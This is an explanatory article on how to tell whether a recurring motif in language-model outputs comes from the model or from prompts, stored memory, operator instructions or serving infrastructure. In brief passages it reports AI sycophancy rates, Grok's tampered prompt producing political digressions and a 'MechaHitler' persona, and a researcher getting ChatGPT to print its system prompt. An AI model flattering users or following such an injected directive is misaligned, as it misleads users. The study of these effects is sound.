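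### A thousand outputs from one prompt

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how often a motif appears in responses to one prompt, but it doesn't show whether the rate holds for other prompts. Suppose 300 of 1,000 stories from one prompt contain a lantern. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 27 to 33 per cent, but it applies only to this model with these settings and this prompt. The rate for a differently worded request could be 2 per cent, and another thousand stories from the original prompt would not reveal that.

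*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the variation from rerunning a model from the variation from choosing new questions. Psychologists have known about this difference since 1973, when Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Experimenters tested a few words and drew conclusions about language in general, as if the choice of words made no difference. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies the same criticism to claims about what GPT-4 can do.

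Survey researchers have a formula for the cost of repeated sampling from the same source, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of how to measure cultural values in language models, applies to repeated answers:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of outputs per prompt, and ρ measures how much more alike outputs from one prompt are than outputs from different prompts. Dividing the total number of outputs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent outputs. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand stories are equivalent to about 714 independent ones when they come from 200 prompts, about 170 when they come from 20 prompts, and only about ten when they come from a single prompt. With one prompt, the researcher also cannot estimate ρ.

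A simple solution is to calculate the lantern rate for each prompt and treat those rates as the data, so that 20 prompts give 20 observations. Alternatively, researchers can use a mixed-effects model, which estimates an overall rate while allowing each prompt to have its own. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes this as the approach that psychology and linguistics adopted in response to Clark's fallacy.

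Twenty rewordings of one request are not necessarily 20 independent prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can cause broader bad behaviour, counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all their outputs as one unit. In one measurement, this reduced 195 rows of data to 75 units. Treating the rows as independent could have made the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.6.

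How much the prompt matters depends on what the researcher measures. Haase and colleagues gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, and ran each prompt 100 times on each model. The choice of prompt explained 36 per cent of the variation in how original the ideas were, but only 4 per cent of the variation in how many there were. Differences between runs of the same prompt on the same model explained 11 per cent of the variation in originality and 34 per cent of the variation in number. A motif could follow either pattern, so researchers have to test how sensitive it is to the prompt. All ten prompts concerned a plastic bottle, and the results might differ for another object.

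### Did the prompt supply the name?

Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that many models reuse a small set of names when given this storytelling task, a reproducible tendency that earlier conversations with a user cannot explain. But their 44,782 stories come mostly from variations on one task, and the task itself seems to have supplied some of the words. Sixteen of the 20 models produced Spanish sentences beginning "de repente una gota" ("suddenly a drop"), and some French stories opened with "a simple drop of water". A drop of water was probably one of the pictograms, though a reader who saw only the stories might suspect a shared habit from training.

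No pictogram obviously suggests Elara, but the form of the request had a large effect on repetition in some models. For Qwen 3.5 9B, SR was 13.5 per cent when the pictograms came as a list of words and 1.4 per cent when they came as an image. For Gemma 3 27B, it was about 9 per cent either way, which is better evidence of a tendency that persists through at least one change in the prompt.

The researchers also ran 15 of the models without pictograms, and the stories became more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.271 to 0.312 on a scale where 1 means identical. The pictograms therefore cannot be the main reason for the overall sameness of the stories. But the comparison measured whole stories, so it does not show where the names came from. Near-empty prompts like those of Kwon and Zou would remove more possible cues.

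Even if Elara still appeared after every rewording, counting outputs could not show whether she came from the original training text, from post-training or from the models' response to the chat template. Other researchers found a likely source for a related motif, a character called Elias in a lighthouse, only by searching an open model's post-training data.

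## Stored memory, hidden instructions and shared servers

In a consumer product, the company's software can insert several pages of text about the user at the start of a chat that looks empty. Before attributing a motif in such a chat to the model, a tester needs to know how that text gets there and which settings keep it out.

### How an old chat gets into a new one

The simplest kind of stored memory is a saved note of a single fact, such as where the user lives. ChatGPT has had this feature since April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the system relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore, to write a note, so it left out much of what users said.

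In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that writes a description of the user based on many past chats. It runs without the user asking, and the description may not use the user's own words.

The text then has to reach the model. When the user opens a new chat, the software usually places the memories in the system prompt, ahead of the first message. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the result as

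p = [M ‖ q]

where M is the set of stored memories, q is the new question and the bars mean that the software joins the two. A stored note about a ship's lamp can therefore act as seeded wording, even though the user's request never mentions the lamp.

Some products also look up old text when it seems relevant. Claude can search a user's past chats, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that these searches appear in the conversation as tool calls, so a tester can spot them and discard the chat. Memories in the system prompt are harder to spot. ChatGPT may list its sources below a response, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response.

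In spring 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger asked ChatGPT to print its system prompt to try to find out what information it was receiving. In Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, he describes the saved notes, a profile of his preferences, interests and past topics, and a log of about 40 recent chats. The log contained every message he had typed but none of ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the log could carry a motif such as a lantern from ChatGPT's earlier replies into a new chat only if the user had also mentioned it, for example by replying "I love the lantern".

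A model's printout of its prompt is not a reliable copy. Rehberger's printout included three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened, and notes sometimes appeared in the wrong section. He found the same structure on two accounts, which is better evidence for the general outline than for any single line.

### The dog in Half Moon Bay

Willison's picture of his dog in a pelican costume shows how such a profile can add a motif. He asked only for the costume, but ChatGPT also added the sea, a flying pelican and the "Half Moon Bay" sign.

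When Willison later had ChatGPT print its summary of him, it included his location and a "particular fondness for pelicans", and linked the two because he had often discussed spotting pelicans around Half Moon Bay. The word "pelican" in his request may have been enough to make the town relevant. A request for a pirate costume might have produced no sign, and he would then have had no reason to suspect that ChatGPT was using the profile.

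A small town's name is unlikely to match the user's own town by chance, so this is good evidence for stored memory even though it is only one picture. A stronger test would have been to generate the picture many times with memory on and many times with it off. ChatGPT's explanation, that Willison had mentioned being there, is some further evidence because the profile did contain that fact. When he asked for the sign to be removed, both the sign and the flying pelican disappeared, but that shows only that the model followed a new instruction.

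A journalist's example in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* is harder to interpret. She asked ChatGPT for a picture of herself based on what it remembered, and the picture showed her wearing a wedding ring although she was no longer married. The ring could have come from an outdated memory or from a guess, since many portraits of adults include one.

Memory can also spoil a test without adding anything odd to the output. Willison was asking ChatGPT to work out where an ambiguous photograph of his neighbourhood was taken when he realised that it could have drawn the answer from his earlier chats. He had to start the experiment again.

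### What ChatGPT writes down

Users often don't know what is in their stored memory, because they didn't ask for it to be saved. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 saved memories from people who had requested their ChatGPT data under European privacy law and donated it. Of the 80 participants, 65 had at least one memory, and those 65 had about 32 each on average. Only 4 per cent of the memories followed an explicit request to remember, store or forget something.

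The researchers identified requests by searching for trigger words, so they would have missed requests phrased differently. But the true number of requests would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that ChatGPT started most of the notes.

About 52 per cent of the notes contained psychological information, most often a desire. One example describes a fear of failure in major career decisions. Such a note could bring the same anxious theme into poems, stories and advice without adding any distinctive word that the user would recognise. Dash and colleagues judged 84 per cent of memories to be directly grounded in what the user had said. The rest could bring ideas the user never expressed into later contexts.

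These figures cover saved notes only, and the participants were regular users with at least 100 conversations. OpenAI has since introduced a new architecture, which Thurrott (2026) dates to 4 June 2026. According to *Dreaming*, it relies on the background process and updates memories as time passes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there. The memory text included in a tester's chats can therefore change between two sessions even if the tester has done nothing in between.

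OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's new memory system on whether it carries forward useful facts, follows preferences and stays up to date. All three criteria measure whether ChatGPT uses memory when it should. Someone investigating a motif needs to measure instead how often memory affects an answer when it should not.

### Testing memory on unrelated questions

PersistBench measures this directly. Pulipaka and colleagues assign a domain, such as health, finance or education, to each memory and each question. *Cross-domain leakage* happens when irrelevant memories from another domain inappropriately influence an answer. Using a relevant memory from another domain does not count.

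The benchmark has 200 test cases for leakage, each with a question and a set of memories. To write them, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent users and questions, tried these on three models, and kept altering the ones that came closest to causing leakage. They then checked the best cases on three other models, added irrelevant memories to make the sets more realistic, and had people review every case. Each finished set contains 4 to 16 memories.

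For each case, the researchers put the memories into a system prompt modelled on those of real products and collected three answers. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. A case failed if any of its three answers failed.

Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53 per cent. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, and a reasoning version of Qwen3 had the highest, at 91 per cent. The rate was 18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 59.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 86 per cent for Grok 4.

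These percentages don't mean that memory distorts half of all ordinary answers. The researchers searched for cases that cause trouble, and the rule of counting any failure in three raises the figure further. If every case were equally risky, a model that failed 53 per cent of them would fail on a single answer with probability r, where

1 − (1 − r)³ = 0.53

which gives r = 22 per cent. If instead some cases always caused leakage and the rest never did, the rate for single answers would also be 53 per cent. The true figure for such a model lies between the two.

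The most useful part for attributing a motif is a control in which the researchers shuffled the memories among the cases, so that each question came with memories from a different invented user. Failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. The original failures therefore depended heavily on the content of the memories and were not mainly caused by a long system prompt or a judge that over-reports leakage.

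The pairing of memory and question matters because leakage often follows a shared word or theme. In 50 of the cases, a broad concept connected two otherwise unrelated domains, and models failed these 47.4 per cent of the time on average. They failed 52.5 per cent of the time on average when a phrase in the question directly matched one in the memories. The lantern user's note about a ship's lamp would be more likely to affect a story about finding the way home than a question about tax. A tester who tried only the tax question could wrongly conclude that memory had no effect.

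A low leakage rate can also mean that a model makes little use of memory at all. GPT-4o failed only 13 per cent of leakage cases, but it failed 53 per cent of a separate set of questions that required a stored fact. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both, failing 18 and 2 per cent respectively.

Another 200 cases in the benchmark test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users instead of answering accurately. The median failure rate on these was about 97 per cent, and switching memory off reduced failures substantially. A belief that recurs across a model's answers may therefore come from a stored note of the user's own views.

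### The same memories in a different layout

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changed only how the memories were laid out. Products often insert them as one flat list. The researchers had a model sort the same memories under headings such as "Health" and "Schedule", then reran the PersistBench cases on seven models.

The best version, which let the sorting model add its own headings, cut leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points. The researchers write "8.8%", but their examples, such as DeepSeek V3.2's fall from 69 to 55 per cent, show that they mean percentage points. The average starting rate was about 56 per cent, so leakage fell by roughly a sixth. A fixed set of eleven headings cut leakage by 5.7 points, and the same set with subheadings cut it by 4.2.

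The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Before any restructuring, GLM-4.7 failed 58.5 per cent of leakage cases in this study, compared with 47 per cent in the original, while GPT-OSS-120B failed 51 per cent, compared with 59.5 per cent. Differences between the two studies' set-ups therefore shifted failure rates by about as much as the average improvement. The direction is more certain, because leakage fell in all seven models. If the layout made no difference and each model were equally likely to improve or worsen, all seven would improve less than 1 per cent of the time.

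An operator could change how often a motif appears just by rearranging the stored notes, even if the model, the user and the stored facts stay the same. Sycophancy barely changed, from 96.5 to about 95 per cent, so layout does not affect every influence of memory equally.

Filtering has a larger effect but also removes memories the user would want. Hannoon and colleagues included only memories close enough in meaning to the question. Leakage fell from 56.2 to 24.4 per cent, but failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 23.3 to 71.3 per cent.

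### What each setting removes

Testers need to know what reaches the model at the start of a chat, and the names of privacy settings are a poor guide to this. ChatGPT's temporary chats and Claude's incognito chats both stay out of the user's history, but that is about what happens after the chat.

| Setting | What it removes | What can still reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Memory off | Personalisation from remembered information | Probably custom instructions, which are a separate feature; limited safety context |
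| ChatGPT, only "Reference chat history" off | Information drawn from past chats | Saved memories |
| ChatGPT, personalised temporary chat | Nothing already in the account | Existing memories, custom instructions and plugins |
| ChatGPT, unpersonalised temporary chat | Memories, custom instructions and plugins | Limited safety context |
| Claude, incognito chat | Stored memory | Personal preferences and custom styles |
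| Claude, memory off for one chat | Stored memory and searches of past chats | Probably preferences and styles, since the switch covers only memory |
| New account | Notes and instructions in the old account | Device and location details; any memory the user imports |
| API call with no added history | The consumer product's memory and instructions | Text the developer adds; the provider's defaults; the chat template |

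The safety context in the table is information from earlier conversations. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may use it in rare, high-risk situations even when personalisation is off. It is unlikely to be the source of a lantern motif, but a user investigating a recurring theme such as despair could not entirely rule it out.

Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* confirms that preferences and styles remain available in incognito mode, so a list of favourite writers could mislead one of Piper's readers there. Anyone testing for a motif should clear those fields first.

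Deleting the chat in which a motif began is not enough either, because both ChatGPT and Claude can keep a memory after the user deletes the conversation it came from. When a user switches off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules the information it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days, and it warns that memory changes can take time to spread through its systems. A tester who deletes a memory and starts sampling a minute later may still be sampling with it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option is even less suitable for a test, because it reduces references to something but leaves the source in place.

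Claude's memory can be paused or reset. Pausing keeps the stored notes for use when the user turns memory back on, while resetting permanently deletes them, including project notes. Users can also turn memory off for a single chat. That chat neither uses nor adds to memory, but it stays in the user's history, where Claude can find it by searching in a later chat.

A new account starts without the notes stored on the old one. On Rehberger's second account, which he had hardly used until a few weeks before, the section for facts about the user read "Nothing yet". But the system prompt on a test account still included the device, browser, country and local hour. An evening hour in the prompt could conceivably make cosy scenes more likely, though nobody would notice that it was a source.

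Users can also transfer memories between companies' products, for example with an experimental Anthropic feature that imports them from other AI services into Claude. Someone who imported their ChatGPT profile and then saw lanterns in both products might treat the two as independent evidence, even though both models had received the same notes.

Google's Gemini similarly uses past chats by default and offers temporary chats. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* describes these as a way to avoid influencing future chats, so a test run in one should not affect later chats. Earlier chats must not affect the test either, and Android Authority reports that temporary chats cannot use previous discussions to personalise their responses.

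### One political subject in every reply

None of the consumer settings removes the operator's instructions. When Grok began raising "white genocide" in May 2025, a user who cleared every memory and opened a new account would not have removed the cause.

xAI's statement, which 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes, dates the change to about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Someone had modified the prompt of the bot that answers users on the social network X, and the digressions lasted a few hours. xAI said that the change had bypassed its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and that it had reversed it.

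This is a company's account of its own failure, and the statement does not name the political topic or give the instruction's wording. The sudden start and stop support the explanation, but temporarily switching to another model could produce the same pattern.

Outsiders could have run a more direct test while it was happening. The bot on X used the modified prompt, so they could have asked it a question about baseball, then sent the same question to the same Grok model through the API with an empty system prompt. If South Africa had come up only in the answer on X, the model's training alone could not have explained it.

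xAI afterwards published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as The Decoder (2025) reports. Publication helps a tester only if the published text matches what the servers are using. An unauthorised edit like the one in May is exactly the kind of change that might not appear there.

Two months later Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", so xAI removed a directive from its prompt. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed out that chatbots first train on unfiltered online text. He thought the changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce toxic material from that text. If he is right, removing the directive would stop the behaviour, but the model would keep what it had learned in training.

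Most hidden instructions are mundane. Rehberger's outline of ChatGPT's system prompt included the current date and rules for matching the user's tone. But even a tone rule could sustain a motif. If a user writes wistfully and the operator has told the model to match the user's tone, wistful images may recur in sessions that contain no stored memory of that user.

### Caches, batches and other people's data

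Many users share the same servers, but ordinary prompt caching should not cause a lantern in one person's chat to appear in another's. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt, the server can store the numbers that the model computed for that text and reuse them. Those numbers depend only on the shared text and the weights, so reusing them saves computation without giving the model any words that were not already in the request.

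An application can also store complete answers and return one when somebody repeats a question. A researcher who sends the same prompt 100 times might then receive one story 100 times and mistake the repetition for an extreme fixation in the model. Exact duplicates at a high temperature suggest that the application is returning a stored answer.

Some faults expose other users' data. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. This was a serious breach of privacy, but showing a title in the sidebar does not put it in the model's context. To explain a motif, a fault would have to insert another user's text into the request or send the user a reply meant for someone else. Either would usually produce an answer that did not fit the question, so these faults, like a misconfigured server, are a poor explanation for the lanterns.

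Batching, in which a server processes several requests at once to use its hardware efficiently, has a subtler effect. In a standard model, the calculation for each request uses only that request's own text, but the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so the order can affect the total. If a machine keeps three significant figures, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

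Real rounding errors are far smaller, but they can matter when two tokens have almost equal scores. If "lantern" scores only slightly higher than "candle", a different batch could reverse their order and change the rest of the story. Other users' requests can therefore alter an output, even at a temperature close to zero. In some models that divide their work among specialised sub-networks with limited capacity, tokens from different requests can also compete for that capacity.

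Neither effect puts other users' text in the model's context, so there is no reason to expect the model to mention lanterns more often because a stranger was discussing them. Both effects should add noise across many samples rather than a steady preference. A researcher with an open model can check this by running the same prompts one at a time and in large batches, then comparing how often the motif appears.

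### Planting an invented word

A tester can check whether memory is reaching a session by planting a word that the model would not otherwise produce. Suppose the lantern user invents the word "Plindrow" and tells ChatGPT, in an ordinary chat with memory on, "Please remember that the brass lantern on my grandfather's boat was called the Plindrow." The user then opens the memory settings to see whether ChatGPT saved a note.

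A single "plindrow" in a later story is nearly conclusive, whereas a single "lantern" is weak evidence because stories contain lanterns anyway. The nonsense word also avoids the problem with "Kernel Theory", a name that gave the model material for an explanation.

The user then starts new sessions under each setting and makes two kinds of request. The first is a question, "What was the lantern on my grandfather's boat called?", which gives the model a clear reason to use the note. The second is a request for a bedtime story, worded without mentioning boats, grandfathers or lanterns. The user must not type the invented word in these sessions, since that would put it in the context and might also add it to the log of recent messages.

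The user can run temporary chats first and ordinary chats last, because temporary chats add nothing to ChatGPT's memory unless the user saves them. When comparing several settings or products, planting a different word for each is safer, because if a word turns up in the wrong place, the user knows which session it came from.

According to OpenAI's help pages, a planted word could reappear in an ordinary ChatGPT chat or a personalised temporary chat, but should not reappear in an unpersonalised temporary chat. In Claude, a word planted in stored memory should not appear in an incognito chat, but one planted in the user's preferences still could. An API call containing only the question should not produce the word. If it did, the tester should first look for text that the application had added.

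The ordinary chat is a check on the test. If the model cannot name the lantern there, the system may never have stored the word, so researchers cannot conclude anything from its absence elsewhere.

### What a missing word leaves open

Suppose the ordinary chat produces the word and 30 unpersonalised chats do not. By the calculation used earlier for empty samples, the word's rate in unpersonalised chats could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. More chats would lower that limit, but they would not solve the deeper problem that memory can affect an answer without repeating anything the user planted.

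Rehberger asked ChatGPT three times about specific one-off conversations from about a year earlier, and each time it could not retrieve them. Yet his system prompt at the time contained a long profile of him, which included the observation that he often asked ChatGPT to remember invented keywords to test its memory. A tester who saw only the three failed answers might have wrongly concluded that no memory was active.

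Profiles also contain advice on style. Willison's included a note that he sometimes took a "lighthearted or theatrical approach". The lantern user's might include a note that she enjoys gentle, old-fashioned images. That note would make lanterns more common in her stories without producing "plindrow", so she would pass the marker test even though memory was causing the motif she was investigating.

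Experiments have found evidence of such traces. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave models stored memories belonging to invented users and collected the models' replies to routine tasks. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to infer facts about the memories from those replies. They compared the classifier with another model that judged whether the text revealed the fact.

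For Claude Opus 4.6, the classifier's rate of correct detections exceeded its rate of false alarms by 0.319, compared with 0.058 for the judge, where zero would mean guessing. The classifier was still unreliable in individual cases. When the researchers allowed it only as many false alarms as the judge, it detected 14 per cent of the facts that were present, while the judge detected 8.2 per cent. But the difference shows that a memory can leave statistical traces in replies, and that a reader would miss them.

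Besides looking for a planted word, the user should therefore compare how often the motif itself appears with memory on and with memory off. She could request 100 bedtime stories under each setting, mixing the order and changing nothing else. If 12 of the stories with memory on and 3 of those with it off contained a lantern, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Following the control in PersistBench, she could also ask a friend with a different history to send the same requests from his account with memory on. If lanterns were common only in her stories, the content of her notes would probably be the reason.

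Even if the rates were equal, the result would apply only to these requests and this motif. Memory might still change the stories in some way she had not counted, or affect how often lanterns appeared when a request was closer to a stored note. A researcher who needs to exclude stored memory altogether must control all the text that enters the model, which in practice means running an open model directly, as Kwon and Zou did.

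## Removing and varying the wording of the prompt

A clean start removes all of the context except the prompt, which can suggest a motif without naming it. For example, a request for a story about a child walking home in the dark doesn't mention a lantern, but it may lead a model to include one, as many human writers would.

Prompt neutralisation removes or replaces wording that could suggest the motif. The first step is to delete the motif's name, but other words can also suggest it by association, and even the structure of a sentence can carry over into the answer.

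### Repeated words

The most direct cue is an earlier use of the word. Ren and Wang (2026) measured its strength in *Automatic or Controlled?*, using sentences with many plausible endings, such as one in which Greg realises that he is missing his ring, though it could equally be his wallet or keys. Each of 21 target words completed four such sentences, with one, three or seven unrelated sentences in between. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to the target each time.

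By the fourth sentence, when the word had already appeared three times, its log-probability had risen by 2.1 to 4.1 in the seven base models, which have had no post-training, and by 0.6 to 1.9 in the eight post-trained models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a typical word became 8 to 62 times as likely in the base models and about 2 to 6 times as likely in the post-trained models. People also become more likely to produce a word after seeing it. Volunteers who completed similar sentences produced the target word 11 per cent of the time without having seen it, 28 per cent after one exposure and 42 per cent after three.

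As more sentences intervened, the effect faded measurably in the post-trained models but not in the base models. A word near the start of a long prompt may therefore have less effect on a chat assistant than one next to the request. The largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the leading products.

In another experiment, models sorted nouns into living and nonliving things. Base models became more confident of the right answer when a noun was repeated. But when Ren and Wang replaced the models' earlier answers with dots, only about 15 per cent of the improvement remained, and seven of the eight post-trained models did worse on repeated nouns than on new ones. Most of the benefit had come from having the earlier answers in context. Similarly, when a tester tries several wordings in one chat, the model's earlier answers can affect its later ones.

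### Associated words and themes

A prompt can also raise the probability of words it does not contain. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) introduced the term *semantic leakage* for answers that are more closely related to an irrelevant word in the prompt than they would be in ordinary writing. For example, given a prompt about a man who likes yellow, a model may make him a school bus driver. The paper reports leakage across 13 models, using 109 examples about animals, food, music and other subjects.

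Post-trained models tended to leak more than base models, although Ren and Wang found that post-trained models responded less to repetition of the same word. The two measurements are too different to compare directly. Still, deleting a motif's name from a chat prompt may not remove most of the prompt's influence.

*Guilt by Association* (2026) tested whether an irrelevant detail about one person influences a model's answers about another. In one version of a prompt, Henry likes koalas and the model has to complete a sentence about Henry's favourite food. In another, Henry likes koalas but the sentence is about Michael's favourite food. The study used 246 such prompts in three versions each, and the irrelevant concept still influenced the answers when it was attached to the wrong person. Henry's tastes are not evidence about Michael's, so reasonable inference from the details given about a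 person cannot explain the effect.

The control prompts in that study contained only the sentence to complete, so they show what the model writes with no opening sentence. A matched opening, such as one in which Henry likes bicycles, would isolate the effect of mentioning koalas more precisely.

*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) suggests that leakage may be partly useful, because picking up associations helps keep a text coherent. For example, a lantern is a reasonable detail in a story that opens in a ship's chandlery. A test for leakage therefore needs to compare how often the model mentions lanterns with how often people do after the same opening.

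Themes can also carry over after the subject changes. In *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models an evocative paragraph on a theme such as an Arctic expedition or a volcanic eruption, then two exchanges of neutral technical text, and then a creative task such as inventing a name or a tagline. The control condition differed only in replacing the evocative paragraph with a dry technical specification. Another model judged how much the theme had influenced each result, and most of the 17 models tested scored within a narrow, moderate range.

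The two opening texts differed in style as well as theme, so some of the influence could have come from the model matching the vivid style. A second vivid paragraph on a different theme would have been a closer match. Qin and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a useful ability in an assistant. For someone testing a motif, it means the cue may be several messages back, in text unrelated to the request.

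### Sentence structure

English speakers can write "gave the man the book" or "gave the book to the man". People who have just read one of these constructions are more likely to use it. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They gave seven base models a sentence, such as one about giving a toy to a man, followed by the start of another, "The student sent the", and examined how each model finished it.

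The researchers compared the results after a matching sentence with three baselines: no earlier sentence, an earlier sentence with neither construction, and one with the opposite construction. Each construction was most common after a matching sentence. All seven models used the construction more often then than after no sentence or a neutral one, even when the two sentences had no words or subject in common.

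Completions that repeated the structure also repeated more words. Phi-2's completions scored 4.3 out of 100 for shared word sequences when they used a different structure and 6.7 when they used the same one. When the second sentence began with a noun from the first, the scores were 5.1 and 10.1. Some of this overlap is expected, because a completion that reuses the structure of "to a man" is likely to reuse the words "to a". The comparison also groups completions by the structure they turned out to have, so it cannot show that repeating the structure caused the words to repeat.

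The program that labelled the constructions also made mistakes. In completions from one model, only half of the constructions it labelled as the "to the man" type were actually that type. Random errors of this kind usually make a difference look smaller, so they probably didn't cause the effect. If other constructions behave similarly, a model given a prompt full of comparisons beginning "like a" will write more comparisons, and a model that often writes about lanterns will have more opportunities to mention one.

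### Showing letter pairs without asking for them

Priming experiments usually leave the model free to use the cue. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether models can follow the rules of an invented language. To check whether unusual output might come merely from seeing unusual text in the prompt, they included a condition in which the cue was present but the model had no reason to use it for the task.

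The invented language used pairs of letters that are rare in English. In the baseline condition, the prompt asked for an English story of about 20 sentences and did not include the list of letter pairs. In the exposure condition, the prompt included the list but still asked for an ordinary English story. In the third condition, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. Each model wrote 50 stories per condition. The table gives the median share of letter pairs that came from the list, after the researchers removed text surrounding the stories.

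| Model | No list | List shown, English requested | Invented language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The instruction mattered far more than the exposure, but exposure alone had a detectable effect in every model that they tested. Zimmerman and colleagues report its size as Cliff's delta:

δ = P(A > B) − P(A < B)

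Here A is the share in a random story from the exposure condition and B is the share in a random baseline story. A delta of 0 means that neither tends to be higher, and 1 means that A is always higher. Delta was 0.58 for GPT-4o, 0.93 for OLMo and 1.00 for Qwen. Every Qwen story in the exposure condition therefore contained a larger share of the rare pairs than every baseline story, even though the typical share was only about 2 per cent. Delta measures how consistently A exceeds B, so it can be large even when the difference is small.

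For Llama, a base model, delta was 0.32, and the researchers had only the uncleaned text. Llama's output in the exposure condition did not differ reliably from its attempts at the invented language, mainly because it rarely managed to write in the language.

Because of a copying error, two thirds of the exposure runs used one wording and the rest used a second, although the runs were meant to be split evenly among three. The prompts also had small differences besides the list. Neither problem would obviously cause rare letter pairs to appear in English stories, but the results provide less evidence than planned about other wordings.

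An effect this small would be hard to detect for a common word because the word also appears in ordinary uses. Researchers looking for a rare name or an invented term should keep it out of the whole prompt, including examples and instructions about what to avoid. Banning a word can still reduce its frequency, as the lists of forbidden character names did, but the output no longer shows how the model writes when the prompt doesn't mention the word.

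### Prompts without a subject

Removing cues one at a time eventually leaves a prompt with no subject. Kwon and Zou wrote 36 such prompts, six in each of six styles: conversational openings ("Actually,"), introductions to reasoning ("Let's break this down."), vague statements ("I want to talk about something."), vague questions ("Shall we explore something?"), the first words of a research article ("This article presents") and punctuation marks.

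The sixteen open models came from four families, and each produced 16,000 of the 256,000 texts. For each text, the software chose a prompt at random and sent it without a chat template, so the model received only those few words and continued them for up to 4,096 tokens. Another model then labelled the texts by subject, and the researchers left out the 3.8 per cent it could not label.

| Family | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts at advanced or expert level |
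|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama | lowest of the four | 1.9% | 27.6% |

Llama leaned towards literature, psychology and philosophy, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, perhaps because it was trained on many of them. The families also differed within subjects. When they wrote about programming, Llama and Qwen favoured Python, while DeepSeek favoured the much older Fortran.

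The labelling model belonged to the GPT-OSS family, so Kwon and Zou had Gemini and Claude models relabel about 33,000 of the texts. All three gave the same label in 63 per cent of cases, and many disagreements were between neighbouring subjects such as medicine and biology. Each labeller put more than half of GPT-OSS's output in programming and mathematics, so that result does not depend on GPT-OSS labelling its own output.

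To test whether a few unusual prompts were responsible, the researchers repeatedly split the 36 prompts into two halves and compared the subjects each half produced. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The divergence between halves averaged 0.064, about the same as the divergence between the two closely related GPT-OSS models (about 0.06).

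Each half always contained three prompts in each style, so this check could not detect an effect of style. Kwon and Zou found one when they compared the styles directly. Mathematics and programming ranked at or near the top after the conversational, reasoning and punctuation prompts, whereas the article openings led to more medicine and biology. The overall percentages therefore depend on the mix of prompts. Comparisons between families are safer because every family received the same mix.

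### Why no wording is neutral

Any opening is more common in some kinds of writing than in others. For a program that predicts text, the relative chance of two subjects after an opening x is

P(A | x) / P(B | x) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

The first ratio on the right compares how common the two subjects are overall, and the second compares how common the opening is in each. Suppose the training text contains twice as much cooking as mathematics, but "Let's break this down" is ten times as common in mathematical writing. The odds of mathematics over cooking after that opening are then ½ × 10, or 5 to 1, even though the opening mentions neither subject.

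A real model only approximates this calculation, and post-training changes it further. But the formula explains why even a question mark is a cue, since question marks are more common in quizzes and forum threads than in contracts. An empty prompt is also a cue, because the model then has to predict how a document begins, which is often with a title or greeting.

Subject-free prompts also do not measure how often a motif appears in ordinary use. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2 per cent of its texts, but it does not necessarily perform worse than the other model families on legal benchmarks. Similarly, a model that never mentions a lantern when prompted with "Actually," might include one in a third of its bedtime stories.

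### Restoring the chat template

When Kwon and Zou put their prompts back into the usual template, the models often replied with a short question instead of an essay or a program. Given "Let's think step by step.", a model might ask what the user wanted to think through. The replies changed because post-training teaches models to find out what a user wants.

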